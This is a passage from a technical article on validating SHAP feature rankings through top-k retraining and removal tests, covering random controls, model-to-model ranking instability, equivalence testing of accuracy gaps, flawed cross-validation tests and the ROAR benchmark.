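Those experiments didn't test SHAP. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP-ranked features with random ones across 30 combinations of six tabular datasets and five types of model. On average, the SHAP ranking had no advantage, with a difference of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35).

This comparison scored a new model by the share of held-out cases on which it made the same prediction as an existing target model. Copying the target's mistakes would therefore raise the new model's score but lower its accuracy. The comparison used the rankings to choose which features to vary in the new model's training cases, rather than which columns to keep. It is therefore not a top-k retraining test, and it doesn't show that a model retrained on SHAP's top five features would do no better than one retrained on a random five.

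The average also obscures large gains and losses in agreement. On a mushroom dataset, using the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. Testing only the decision tree would have made SHAP look clearly successful. Magara and colleagues found no rule for predicting when the ranking would help.

### Ten satellite bands

Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, ran a top-k retraining test with random and bottom-ranked controls. The task was to identify the crop in each pixel of satellite images of French farmland. Each location has 38 to 61 images taken over time, and each image has ten bands that record light in different ranges of wavelengths. The dataset had 1,455 image patches for training, 482 for validation and 496 for testing.

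The main experiments used seven crops that the network could already recognise well. The score was the mean intersection over union. For each crop, this divides the number of pixels correctly labelled as that crop by the number with that label in either the prediction or the ground truth. The score is the average over the crops and ranges from 0 to 1.

They trained the full model twice, as Run A and Run B, with the same code, settings and random seed. The two networks still differed because some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. Both networks were about equally accurate, with scores of 0.9131 and 0.9137.

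To rank the bands, they estimated Shapley values by adding bands to an all-zero input in 30 orders per patch. They averaged the signed values over patches and crops, whereas a standard global SHAP ranking averages absolute values. Run A's top five were the red band, a "red-edge" band (one of three between red and infrared), a near-infrared band and both short-wave infrared bands.

The ranking passed the usual checks. The high-ranked bands were in parts of the spectrum that experts already associate with vegetation. When the researchers hid bands from the trained network in ranked order, the probability it assigned to the correct crop fell much faster than when they hid them in random order. Run B's ranking also passed these checks.

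They then trained networks from scratch on different sets of bands. The table gives average test scores over five seeds, or three seeds for the single band and the sets ranked by magnitude.

| Bands kept | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.911 | 0.002 |
| Run A, top five | 0.889 | 0.004 |
| Run A, bottom five | 0.905 | 0.003 |
| One random set of five | 0.902 | 0.006 |
| Run B, top five | 0.905 | 0.004 |
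| Run B, bottom five | 0.898 | 0.003 |
| Run A by magnitude, top five | 0.901 | 0.002 |
| Run A by magnitude, bottom five | 0.895 | 0.003 |
| Green band only | 0.803 | 0.004 |

Run A's bottom five features beat its top five by about 0.016, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p=0.048$). The researchers had calculated Run A's ranking on the same patches they used for testing, but that could only have helped the top five.

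They also retrained on 20 more random sets. With the same seed for every set, Run A's top five scored 0.885, the lowest of the 23 sets. All 21 random sets scored higher, so the formula gives $p=(1+21)/22=1$, the worst possible result for the ranking.

Most sets of five bands had similar scores. The standard deviation across sets was 0.0058, compared with 0.0040 from changing the seed alone. If the two sources of variation are independent, the choice of bands contributed a standard deviation of about 0.004, about the same as the seed. But the bands were not completely interchangeable, since the green band alone scored 0.11 below the full set.

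In further checks, the advantage of Run A's bottom five bands over its top five looked less general. When the researchers rotated which part of the data they used for testing, the bottom five did better in four of five rotations and tied in the other, but the average difference of 0.009 was not quite significant. With one, two or three bands instead of five, the top and bottom sets did about equally well.

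They then repeated the comparison on a harder task with all 18 crops, using a ranking from a model trained on that task. Every set of five bands scored 0.026 to 0.032 lower than all ten bands. The top five scored 0.005 above the bottom five and 0.006 above the random set, but neither difference was significant with three seeds per set, so the ranking brought no clear benefit on this task.

### One band changes and the result reverses

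Run B's top five differed from Run A's only in that a red-edge band replaced one of the short-wave infrared bands. This change reversed the result. Run B's top five scored 0.905 and its bottom five 0.898, and the top five scored higher with every seed.

The swap raised the score by 0.016 when the other four bands came from the top of the ranking, but by only 0.007 when they came from the bottom. Across the random sets, including the red-edge band changed the score by an average of 0.003, and including the short-wave band changed it by less than 0.001.

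Error in estimating the Shapley values probably does not explain the swap. Tahiliani and colleagues resampled the test patches and compared the two bands' Shapley values each time. The 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in both runs but had opposite signs, which suggests that the two networks had learned to use the bands differently.

The result also depended on how the Shapley values were averaged. Ranking Run A's bands by the magnitude of their Shapley values replaced the near-infrared band in the top five with another red-edge band. The new top five scored 0.006 higher than the new bottom five, though this difference was not quite significant ($p=0.06$). A standard global SHAP ranking also ignores signs, so an analyst who followed the usual procedure might never have seen Run A's top five score below its bottom five.

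These results don't show that either ranking is unfaithful, because Run A and Run B are different networks and each ranking may describe its own network correctly. But an analyst with only Run A would have reported a failure and one with only Run B a success, and the full models' accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

### How redundant the bands are

To find out why so many sets did well, the researchers measured how much independent information each one held. Their main measure was the participation ratio, calculated from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix of the chosen bands:

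$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The eigenvalues show how the variation divides among independent directions, and their participation ratio is, in effect, the number of independent signals. Two features with correlation $r$ have eigenvalues $1+r$ and $1-r$, so their participation ratio is $2/(1+r^2)$. This is 2 if the features are uncorrelated, 1.1 if their correlation is 0.9 and 1 if they are copies.

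Across all 252 sets of five bands, the ratio ranged from 1.35 to 2.62, whereas five uncorrelated bands would have a ratio of 5. Three combinations of the ten bands accounted for 98.4% of their variation. Run A's bottom five also included two red-edge bands and a near-infrared band that are close neighbours of bands in the top five.

Redundancy helps explain why many sets were enough, but not which set would do best. Run A's top five features had a ratio of 2.39 and its bottom five only 1.81, yet the set with more independent information scored lower after retraining. None of the redundancy measures predicted the scores of the 23 retrained sets.

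The results also depended on the learner. With a simpler model that classified each pixel separately, Run A's top five did better than about 92% of all sets of five, while the bottom five did better than only 19%. The main network could also use each pixel's surroundings, which may have compensated for missing bands. This is another reason to train the control subsets with the same learner as the full model.

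Tahiliani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one network design on one dataset, with at most five seeds per set. The main task used crops that were easy to separate, which limits how much the choice of bands can matter. They also point out that a ranking from a model with ten bands may not suit a model with five. The study shows that a retraining result can reverse between two equally accurate models, but it does not show how often this happens.

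### Why equally accurate models rank features differently

When features overlap, a model can distribute its reliance among them in many ways without changing its predictions. Take the earlier example in which $A'$ is an exact copy of $A$ and the target is $2A+0.8B$. For any $w$ from 0 to 2, the model

$$f_w=wA+(2-w)A'+0.8B$$

predicts the target perfectly. The SHAP scores are $w$ for $A$, $2-w$ for $A'$ and 0.8 for $B$.

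| $w$ | Correct SHAP order | Top two | $R^2$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | $A$, $B$, $A'$ | $A$, $B$ | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | $A$, $A'$, $B$ | $A$, $A'$ | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | $A'$, $B$, $A$ | $A'$, $B$ | 1.00 |

All three models make the same predictions on the data, and all three rankings are correct, but one fails the top-k test. This can happen when equally accurate models weight the features differently.

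The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) finds the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models that perform well. In the example, the weight on $A$ can be anything from 0 to 2, so no single model shows how much an accurate model must rely on $A$.

Chance often decides which of these models an algorithm produces. In gradient boosting, the first tree may split on either of two similar features. That split uses up much of the information they share, so the other feature has less to add in later trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that in an idealised version of boosting, the feature chosen first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is more than five.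 Random forests train their trees separately, so the importance of the two features evens out as the number of trees grows.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are interchangeable. Suppose $A$ and $A'$ are interchangeable, and one good model relies more on $A$ while another relies more on $A'$. A ranking that puts them in the same order for both models must be wrong about one model. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

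Balfaqih and Arief (2026) show how large the changes can be in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They trained six models on 47 features to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface. They measured the overlap between two top-five sets as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets, so sharing four of five gives 0.67 and sharing three gives 0.43.

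Retraining the same type of model gave an average overlap of 0.38 for a small neural network and up to 0.80 for boosted trees. The overlap between different types of model averaged 0.44, though their accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%. Each retraining also used a new split of the data, so the changes don't come from training randomness alone. Replacing a model's top five features changed its predictions about four times as much as replacing random ones, so the rankings picked out features that the models used.

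The correlation between full rankings can hide this instability. Different models' rankings of all 47 features correlated at 0.83 or higher, largely because the models agreed on which features barely mattered. The overlap between top-$k$ sets is more relevant than this correlation because a top-$k$ test depends on the features near the cut-off. Even a high overlap doesn't rule out this instability, since Run A and Run B shared four of their five bands.

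### Repeating the ranking over several models

Before comparing models, the analyst should check that SHAP gives the same ranking when run twice on the same model. Many SHAP algorithms use random samples, so scores can change even when the model doesn't. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated disagreement caused by this sampling from disagreement caused by retraining the model, for explanations of single predictions. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on smaller datasets, while sampling caused more on larger ones.

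Averaging over many cases should reduce the sampling noise in a global ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides a test of whether the remaining noise could affect the top $k$. The test compares each feature in the top $k$ with every feature below the cut-off, accounting for the uncertainty in both scores, and confirms the set only if every comparison is significant. If the set is confirmed, more sampling probably wouldn't change the top $k$ for that model, but another model could still have a different top $k$.

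The next step is to train several full models on the same training rows, keep those with nearly equal validation scores, and rank the features for each. Changing the seed is the simplest way to get different models, but the effect depends on what the seed controls. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that neural networks' predictions differed more when the starting weights changed than when only the order of the data changed. Hyperparameters can matter too, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings changed the selected genes without a corresponding change in accuracy.

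Counting how often each feature reaches the top $k$ shows which parts of the ranking are stable. In the crop study, only three bands were in the top five for all four full models the researchers trained. A single summary number may not reflect changes in the rest of the top $k$. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a score that takes the feature most often in the top $k$ and measures how far it falls short of appearing there in every model. For the four crop models, this score would be zero, the best possible value, because three bands were always in the top five, even though the other two places changed.

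The analyst can then run the top-k test for each ranking, using the same random sets each time because they don't depend on the ranking. With five full models, the test needs at most 109 retrained models, one for each of the five top sets, five bottom sets and 99 random sets. This is practical for most tabular data, and for larger networks even a few control subsets are better than none.

Another useful control is a ranking that takes little computation, such as ranking features by their correlation with the target. This ranking uses no information about the full model, so if its top $k$ features do as well as SHAP's, high accuracy after retraining doesn't require knowing what the full model relies on. The importance scores built into many models also take little computation and are another option. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared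 such scores with SHAP for choosing features when searching for formulas that fit data. The two methods tied in the vast majority of cases, and the built-in scores took less computation.

If the rankings disagree, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores over at least 25 models, which in their experiments reduced reversals between features to below 1%. The average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, which is useful for studying the data or planning which measurements to collect. But it can be wrong about the model in use. If that model relies on $A$ and ignores $A'$, the averaged ranking will still show the two as about equally important.

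## Deciding whether two accuracies are close enough

Many studies that retrain on SHAP's top features test whether the accuracy gap is statistically significant and treat a P value above 0.05 as a pass. But a P value that high can mean either that the gap is negligible or that the test set is too small to measure it. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) list interpreting such a P value as "no difference" among the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

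### Why a small test set makes a pass easy

Suppose a study has 100 test patients. The full model correctly classifies 8 patients that the reduced model gets wrong, and the reduced model correctly classifies 3 that the full model gets wrong. The reduced model's accuracy is therefore 5 points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 11.4 points. This includes zero, so the loss isn't statistically significant. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval would run from 3.0 to 7.0 points, and the same loss would be significant.

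In *Prediction of early postoperative complications and transfusion risk after lumbar spinal stenosis*, Rhee, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared models using 48 features with models using 28 chosen for clinical relevance. They reported that the smaller set did not lower the AUC, citing P values above 0.05. Their test set had 53 patients, only five of whom had complications. With so few positive cases, moving one from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.2. The AUC of an existing surgical risk score had a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.73 on the same patients, which shows how imprecise AUC estimates from this test set are.

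Some studies use the same reasoning to choose $k$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Based on Multiparametric MRI for Distinguishing HER2 Expression Level*, removed features in SHAP order until the AUC was significantly lower than the full model's. In one task they cut the features from 11 to three and called the performance similar because the fall in AUC from 0.74 to 0.71 had a P value of 0.36. Yet the smaller model kept only about 88% of the full model's above-chance AUC. Guan and colleagues used a similar rule, as did *Automated identification of Salmonella serotype using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry and machine learning*, which started from 192 features. Under this rule, a study with fewer patients can discard more features.

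### A gap that shows neither a difference nor equivalence

Suppose the full model alone is right on 35 of 1,000 test cases, and the reduced model alone on 25. On the other 940 cases, both models are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the gap. Writing $b$ and $c$ for the two counts and $n$ for the number of cases, the accuracy gap and its standard error are

$$G=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

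The gap is 1 point and the standard error is about 0.77 points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show a difference, but they also don't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

This calculation relies on both models being tested on the same cases. If a study reported only accuracies of 90% and 89%, a reader who treated them as coming from separate groups of patients would get a standard error of 1.37 points for the difference. Reporting $b$ and $c$ lets readers calculate the narrower interval.

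### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first fixes the equivalence margin $\delta$, then assumes that the models differ by at least that much, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test checks whether the data rule out a true gap of $\delta$ or more, and the other whether they rule out a gap of $-\delta$ or less:

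$$T_{+}=\frac{G-\delta}{SE},\qquad T_{-}=\frac{G+\delta}{SE}$$

With a margin of 2 points, the example gives $T_+=-1.29$ and $T_-=3.88$. The data rule out that the reduced model is 2 points better ($p<0.001$), but not that it is 2 points worse ($p=0.098$). Both P values must be below 0.05, so the analyst can't conclude equivalence.

Two tests at the 5% level both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, because this interval leaves out 5% at each end. Here it runs from −0.3 to 2.3 and crosses the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval instead, which is stricter.

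A difference can also be both significant and negligible. The table applies the 2-point margin to five possible results.

| Test cases | Full alone right | Reduced alone right | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | −1.4 to 11.4 | −0.4 to 10.4 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 80 | 30 | 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 3.3 to 6.7 | Yes | No |
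| 1,000 | 35 | 25 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 140 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 | 122 | 118 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | −0.5 to 0.7 | No | Yes |

A non-inferiority test checks only that the reduced model isn't worse than the full model by the margin or more. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it as a way to compare a simpler model with a reference model on the same data. It suits the top-k retraining test because a reduced model that beats the full model doesn't count as evidence that its features are insufficient. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) runs this test at the 2.5% level, so the upper end of the 95% interval must be below the margin. The worked example fails because the upper end of its interval, 2.5 points, isn't below the margin.

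Establishing equivalence can take a lot of data. If the models again differ in correctness on 6% of cases, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points requires about 1,300 test cases when the true gap is zero and about 3,700 when it is 1 point.

Analysts can also use the margin to choose $k$ by keeping the smallest set of features that passes the non-inferiority test. A study with few patients then has to keep more features instead of fewer. The scores have to come from the training rows, as with any rule for choosing $k$.

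### Justifying the margin

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest and fixing it in advance. An analyst who has already seen the results can always choose a margin wide enough to count the two accuracies as equivalent.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) defines the margin for "close enough" as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, one more complicated than the other, and judged that an AUC gain below 0.01 would not justify the extra work. A hospital might weigh missed infections against measurements saved. A 2-point loss of accuracy means 20 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients, and the hospital can decide whether that is too many.

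*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also accepts a known noise floor as a basis for the margin. In a retraining test, the noise floor could be how much accuracy varies between seeds. Unlike a margin based on the consequences of lost accuracy, this one shows only whether the loss from deleting features is small compared with the variation from retraining, not whether the loss is acceptable. Averaging over many runs reduces seed noise but does not remove a consistent loss.

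A noise-based margin also makes the test easier to pass when training is unstable. Knopov and Shvai examined language models trained with 25 different seeds and found that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 points on another. With a margin of one standard deviation, a 6-point loss would pass on the second task but a 0.3-point loss would fail on the first, even if errors were equally serious on both.

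When the aim is to validate a SHAP ranking, a loss of accuracy may have no practical consequences on which to base the margin. The control subsets are then a better guide, and the margin should be clearly smaller than the loss from typical random sets. In the crop study, one random set of five bands scored only 0.009 below all ten, so a margin of 0.01 would be too wide to separate a good ranking from a random choice.

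### Test cases, seeds, splits and rankings

The interval in the worked example covers only variation from the choice of test cases, with both models held fixed. Retraining the models with another seed, splitting the data differently or ranking the features again could also change the gap.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Calculate a paired interval over the test cases | Use more test cases |
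| Training seed | Retrain both models with several seeds | Average over more runs |
| Data split | Repeat the test with new splits | Average over more splits, or collect more data |
| Ranking | Recalculate SHAP values on other rows or for other full models | Use more rows for SHAP, or average over models |

Running more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set, because it reduces only seed noise, which adding test cases leaves unchanged. In Knopov and Shvai's image experiment, each test set had thousands of images, and the variance from sampling them was only about 14% of the variance between runs. In a clinical study with a few hundred test patients, the sampling variance may be the larger of the two.

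Their experiment had just two runs per method. The average AUCs differed by 0.0056, within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Simulations with the same amount of noise gave only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, even for two identical methods. For an 80% chance, the number of runs per method must be at least

$$r=\frac{2s^2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $s=0.008$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises it to 12. If the true difference were 0.0056, they would need about 42.

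The value of $s$ is uncertain. Knopov and Shvai estimated it from five pilot runs per method on a collection of 1,000 small image networks. About two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, partly because they did not include the occasional seed that trained badly. Using the upper end of a confidence interval for the variance raised the success rate from 60–66% to 78–80%, near the 80% target.

When all runs share one test set, the seed-based interval applies only to that set. A conclusion about new patients also has to account for the choice of test cases. Resampling both runs and test cases can account for both sources of variation, but it works poorly with very few runs. Knopov and Shvai found that with two runs and large seed noise, a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only 84% of the time.

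Calculating SHAP values for the same model on different rows can also change the ranking. *Interpretable machine learning models based on multi-dimensional fusion data* predicts whether prostate surgery will leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. Its random forest had the same SHAP ranking on the training and validation patients, but the second and third features swapped places on the test patients. A retraining test at $k=2$ would therefore use different features if the SHAP values were calculated on the test patients.

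Analysts can check one model's ranking by keeping the ranked list fixed and retraining with several seeds on both the full and reduced feature sets. The resulting interval for the difference in accuracy applies to that list, whereas re-ranking in each repetition would test the whole procedure of ranking and retraining.

### Why cross-validation folds are not independent samples

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten accuracy gaps, which analysts often compare with zero in a paired t-test. The test assumes the gaps are independent, but any two training sets share eight-ninths of their rows. Each fold's test rows are also used to train the models for the other nine folds.

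*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies that compared models using statistical tests on cross-validation folds, all from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. In 204 of the studies (97%), the test ignored the dependence between folds.

The size of the error depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the gaps in different folds. If each of $J$ gaps has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2[1+(J-1)\rho]/J$. The sample variance $s^2$ is too small, because its expected value is only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Putting these together gives

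$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar G)\approx s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The ordinary t-test uses only $s^2/J$. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.1, the correct standard error for ten folds is about 1.5 times the t-test's. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times gives 300 gaps but no new patients. If the correlation stays the same, the correct standard error is almost six times the t-test's.

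Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels independently in each. Models trained on the two copies had the same expected accuracy, so a valid test should produce a false positive at most 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, the two most common tests produced false positives 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 rounds.

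In the top-k retraining test, an interval for the accuracy gap that is too narrow may exclude zero and make a negligible gap look significant. It may also fit inside the equivalence margin when the correct interval would not, so the ranking passes without enough evidence.

One remedy is the corrected resampled t-test, which assumes that the correlation $\rho$ equals the share of rows in each test fold, or 0.1 for ten folds. Its false positive rate stayed under control in one set of simulations but exceeded 5% in 44% of the ten-fold scenarios in another. Zeng and colleagues propose SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated), which repeatedly splits the data in half and cross-validates within each half. The halves share no rows, so the correlation can be estimated from their results instead of assumed.

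SHARP controlled false positives reliably, but it trains models on only half the data. A full model with many columns may need more rows than a reduced model, so the accuracy gap could be smaller with half the data than with all of it. Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small samples.

A single split into training and test rows avoids the problem, since the models are fixed and each test case appears once. The paired interval in the worked example is valid here. The result may still depend heavily on the split, so Zeng and colleagues advise against relying on one split in small datasets. They also stress that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false, because a large enough difference would still be significant under a valid test.

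### The DeLong test and nested models

Many top-k studies compare AUCs with the DeLong test. For each positive case, the test calculates the share of negative cases with a lower output, and for each negative case, the share of positive cases with a higher one. It uses the spread of these shares to estimate the standard error of the AUC gap, accounting for both models scoring the same cases. The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error.

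Researchers have disagreed about whether the DeLong test works for nested models, where one model's features are a subset of the other's, as is always the case when comparing a full model with one retrained on its top-k features. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) argued in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* that it doesn't. They simulated 500 patients, fitted logistic regressions with and without a second predictor, and compared the AUCs. When the second predictor was useless, the DeLong test was significant in under 0.6% of simulations instead of the expected 5%.

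The DeLong test also missed real differences. In one setting, it detected a useful predictor only 20% of the time, while a standard regression test did so 61% of the time. If the DeLong test always missed this many differences between nested models, reduced models would pass the accuracy comparison far too easily.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that Vickers and colleagues had misused the DeLong test in their simulation. The test is meant for two fixed models and independent test data, but Vickers and colleagues had scored each model on the patients used to fit it. When Chen and colleagues simulated outputs from fixed models with equal AUCs, the false-positive rate was between 4.4% and 5.4%.

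The reply is convincing on this point. Once trained, each model is a rule that assigns a score to every patient, and the DeLong test's calculation doesn't depend on which columns the rule uses. Vickers and colleagues themselves suspected that reusing the training data was a main cause of the failure, and said that ROC curves need cross-validated or independent data. But cross-validation doesn't make the DeLong test valid. Zeng and colleagues applied the test to cross-validated predictions and found false-positive rates of 21% with one round of cross-validation and 77% with 30.

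Published top-k studies differ on whether they meet the condition:

- Gao and colleagues meet it. They compared the AUCs on 658 held-out patients. They did choose which model to explain partly by its performance on those patients, so the full model's score may be slightly too high.
- Ji and colleagues don't meet it in their feature-removal steps, where they applied the DeLong test to cross-validated AUCs from the training set.
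- The breast MRI study doesn't make clear which patients' predictions went into its DeLong tests, so readers can't tell.

Even a valid DeLong test doesn't establish equivalence, but its P value can be used to estimate a confidence interval for the difference in AUC. Gao and colleagues' random forest lost 0.010 of AUC with five features, which was not significant (P = 0.087). That P value implies a standard error of about 0.006 and a 90% interval from roughly 0 to 0.02. Because the interval extends beyond 0.01, the result doesn't support equivalence within 0.01.

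The test also applies only to the two trained models being compared. According to the 2013 reply, it is not appropriate when the analyst wants to include variation from retraining. A claim that the top $k$ features are enough for a learning algorithm also needs several training runs.

### Losses hidden by an average score

Two models can have the same accuracy or AUC and still differ in ways that matter to users, such as calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. Halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC, because the order of the patients stays the same.

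Models with similar AUCs can still differ in their errors and calibration, as Gao and colleagues' full models did. The AUCs of gradient boosting and the random forest differed by only 0.001. At the thresholds the study chose, gradient boosting missed 33 of the 208 infections in the test set and raised 107 false alarms, while the random forest missed 44 and raised 88. Gradient boosting was adequately calibrated from the start, but the random forest needed a correction. These models differ in algorithm, not features, but a full and a reduced model could differ in the same way.

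The reduced model can match the full model's accuracy while detecting far fewer cases of a rare class. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a complication. The full model detects 15 of them and the reduced model only 5, but the reduced model also raises 10 fewer false alarms. The two models have the same accuracy, but the share of complications detected falls from 75% to 25%.

Losses in one group can also cancel gains in another. If accuracy falls by 9 points among 100 patients from a minority group and rises by 1 point among the other 900, overall accuracy does not change. Knopov and Shvai's average difference was 0.0056, but the difference was +0.028 on one test set and −0.012 on another, both outside their margin of 0.01.

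Keeping only the top $k$ features in a global SHAP ranking makes such losses more likely, because it can remove a feature that matters for only a few patients while overall accuracy barely changes. Analysts should therefore also compare the two models on calibration, detection of rare outcomes and accuracy within important subgroups, and set a separate margin for each.

A claim that the reduced model is equivalent on all of these measures requires every test to succeed, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. Separate claims about individual subgroups do need one. Small subgroups will often give no clear answer. If exactly one of the two models is right on 6% of cases, the 90% interval for a group of 100 patients extends about 4 points on each side of the accuracy gap, which is too wide to fit within a 2-point margin.

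## Removing the top features instead of keeping them

The top-k retraining test can also run in reverse. The analyst deletes the $k$ highest-ranked features, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how far the score falls. If $M_{-k}$ is the score after the deletion, the loss is

$$L_k=M_{\text{full}}-M_{-k}$$

A large loss counts in the ranking's favour, especially if deleting $k$ random features costs much less.

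If a model retrained without the top $k$ features can't match the full model's score, the full model must have drawn some of its accuracy from those features, provided retraining had enough data and suitable settings. Retraining on only the top features can't show this. But the drop in score doesn't show which of the removed features the full model used.

A small loss in performance may mean that the deleted features are unimportant or that the remaining features make up for them. Running both the keeping and the removing tests at the same $k$ helps distinguish these cases. Each example in the table has two features, and the analyst keeps or deletes the one that ranks first.

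| Keeping the top $k$ | Removing the top $k$ | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Large loss | The top features are enough, and the others can't replace them | A feature that matches the target in 90% of cases ranks above a coin flip: 90% accuracy when kept, 50% when removed |
| Small gap | Small loss | The information is redundant, so either set is enough | The same feature ranks above an exact copy: 90% and 90% |
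| Large gap | Large loss | The model needs features from both sets, because $k$ is too small or because features interact | Two features predict the target perfectly together but not at all alone: 50% and 50% |
| Large gap | Small loss | The ranking put weak features first | The coin flip ranks above the informative feature: 50% and 90% |

With ten features, deleting the top five is the same as keeping the bottom five, so the crop study's bottom-five control was also a removal test. Run A lost 0.022 when it kept only the top five bands and 0.006 when it deleted them. Both losses are much smaller than the 0.108 lost when only the green band remained, which fits redundancy better than the other patterns.

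Keeping the top features and removing them can also favour different rankings. For example, in the earlier model $f=A+A'+0.8B$, $A'$ is a copy of $A$ and the correct SHAP ranking is $A$, $A'$, $B$. The table compares the top two features in that ranking with the pair that predicts best.

| Top two features | $R^2$ after keeping them | $R^2$ after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $A'$ (correct ranking) | 0.86 | 0.14 |
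| $A$, $B$ | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Keeping only the top features favours the wrong ranking here, because the right one lists substitutes next to each other and so fills several of the top places with the same information. Removing the top features favours the right ranking, since all the substitutes disappear together and the score collapses. If a ranking does poorly when its top features are kept but the loss is large when they are removed, the cause may therefore be substitutes crowding the top places rather than a wrong ranking.

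### ROAR and its first results

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues; preprint 2018, NeurIPS 2019) made the removal test well known and named it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". At the time, researchers usually judged an attribution method by hiding the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the trained network's accuracy fell. Hooker and colleagues objected that the network had not been trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

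In ROAR, an attribution method ranks the pixels of each image separately. ROAR then replaces the highest-ranked fraction with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network from scratch. The experiments removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels on three image datasets, with five networks trained for each setting. Random rankings and an edge detector served as controls, since neither depends on the model.

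They first checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label:

$$x_j=0.1\,a_jz+d_j\,\eta+0.1\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_j$ is feature $j$ and $z$ is the signal. The label is 1 when $z$ is positive, and $a_j$ is nonzero only for the first four features. The noise $\eta$ affects every feature in proportion to $d_j$, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and tested the worst ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features without retraining, so the worst ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone.

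They took this as a success for retraining, and it is one if the aim is to find informative features. But a least-squares model will generally give the twelve features nonzero weights, because they help cancel the noise that all the features share. Fixing them at a constant spoils the cancellation, so the fall in the original model's accuracy reflects its real reliance on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. The check therefore validates ROAR as a test of what the data contain.

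In the main experiments, a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs was 76.7% accurate. When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images still reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from images unlike those it was trained on rather than from lost information.

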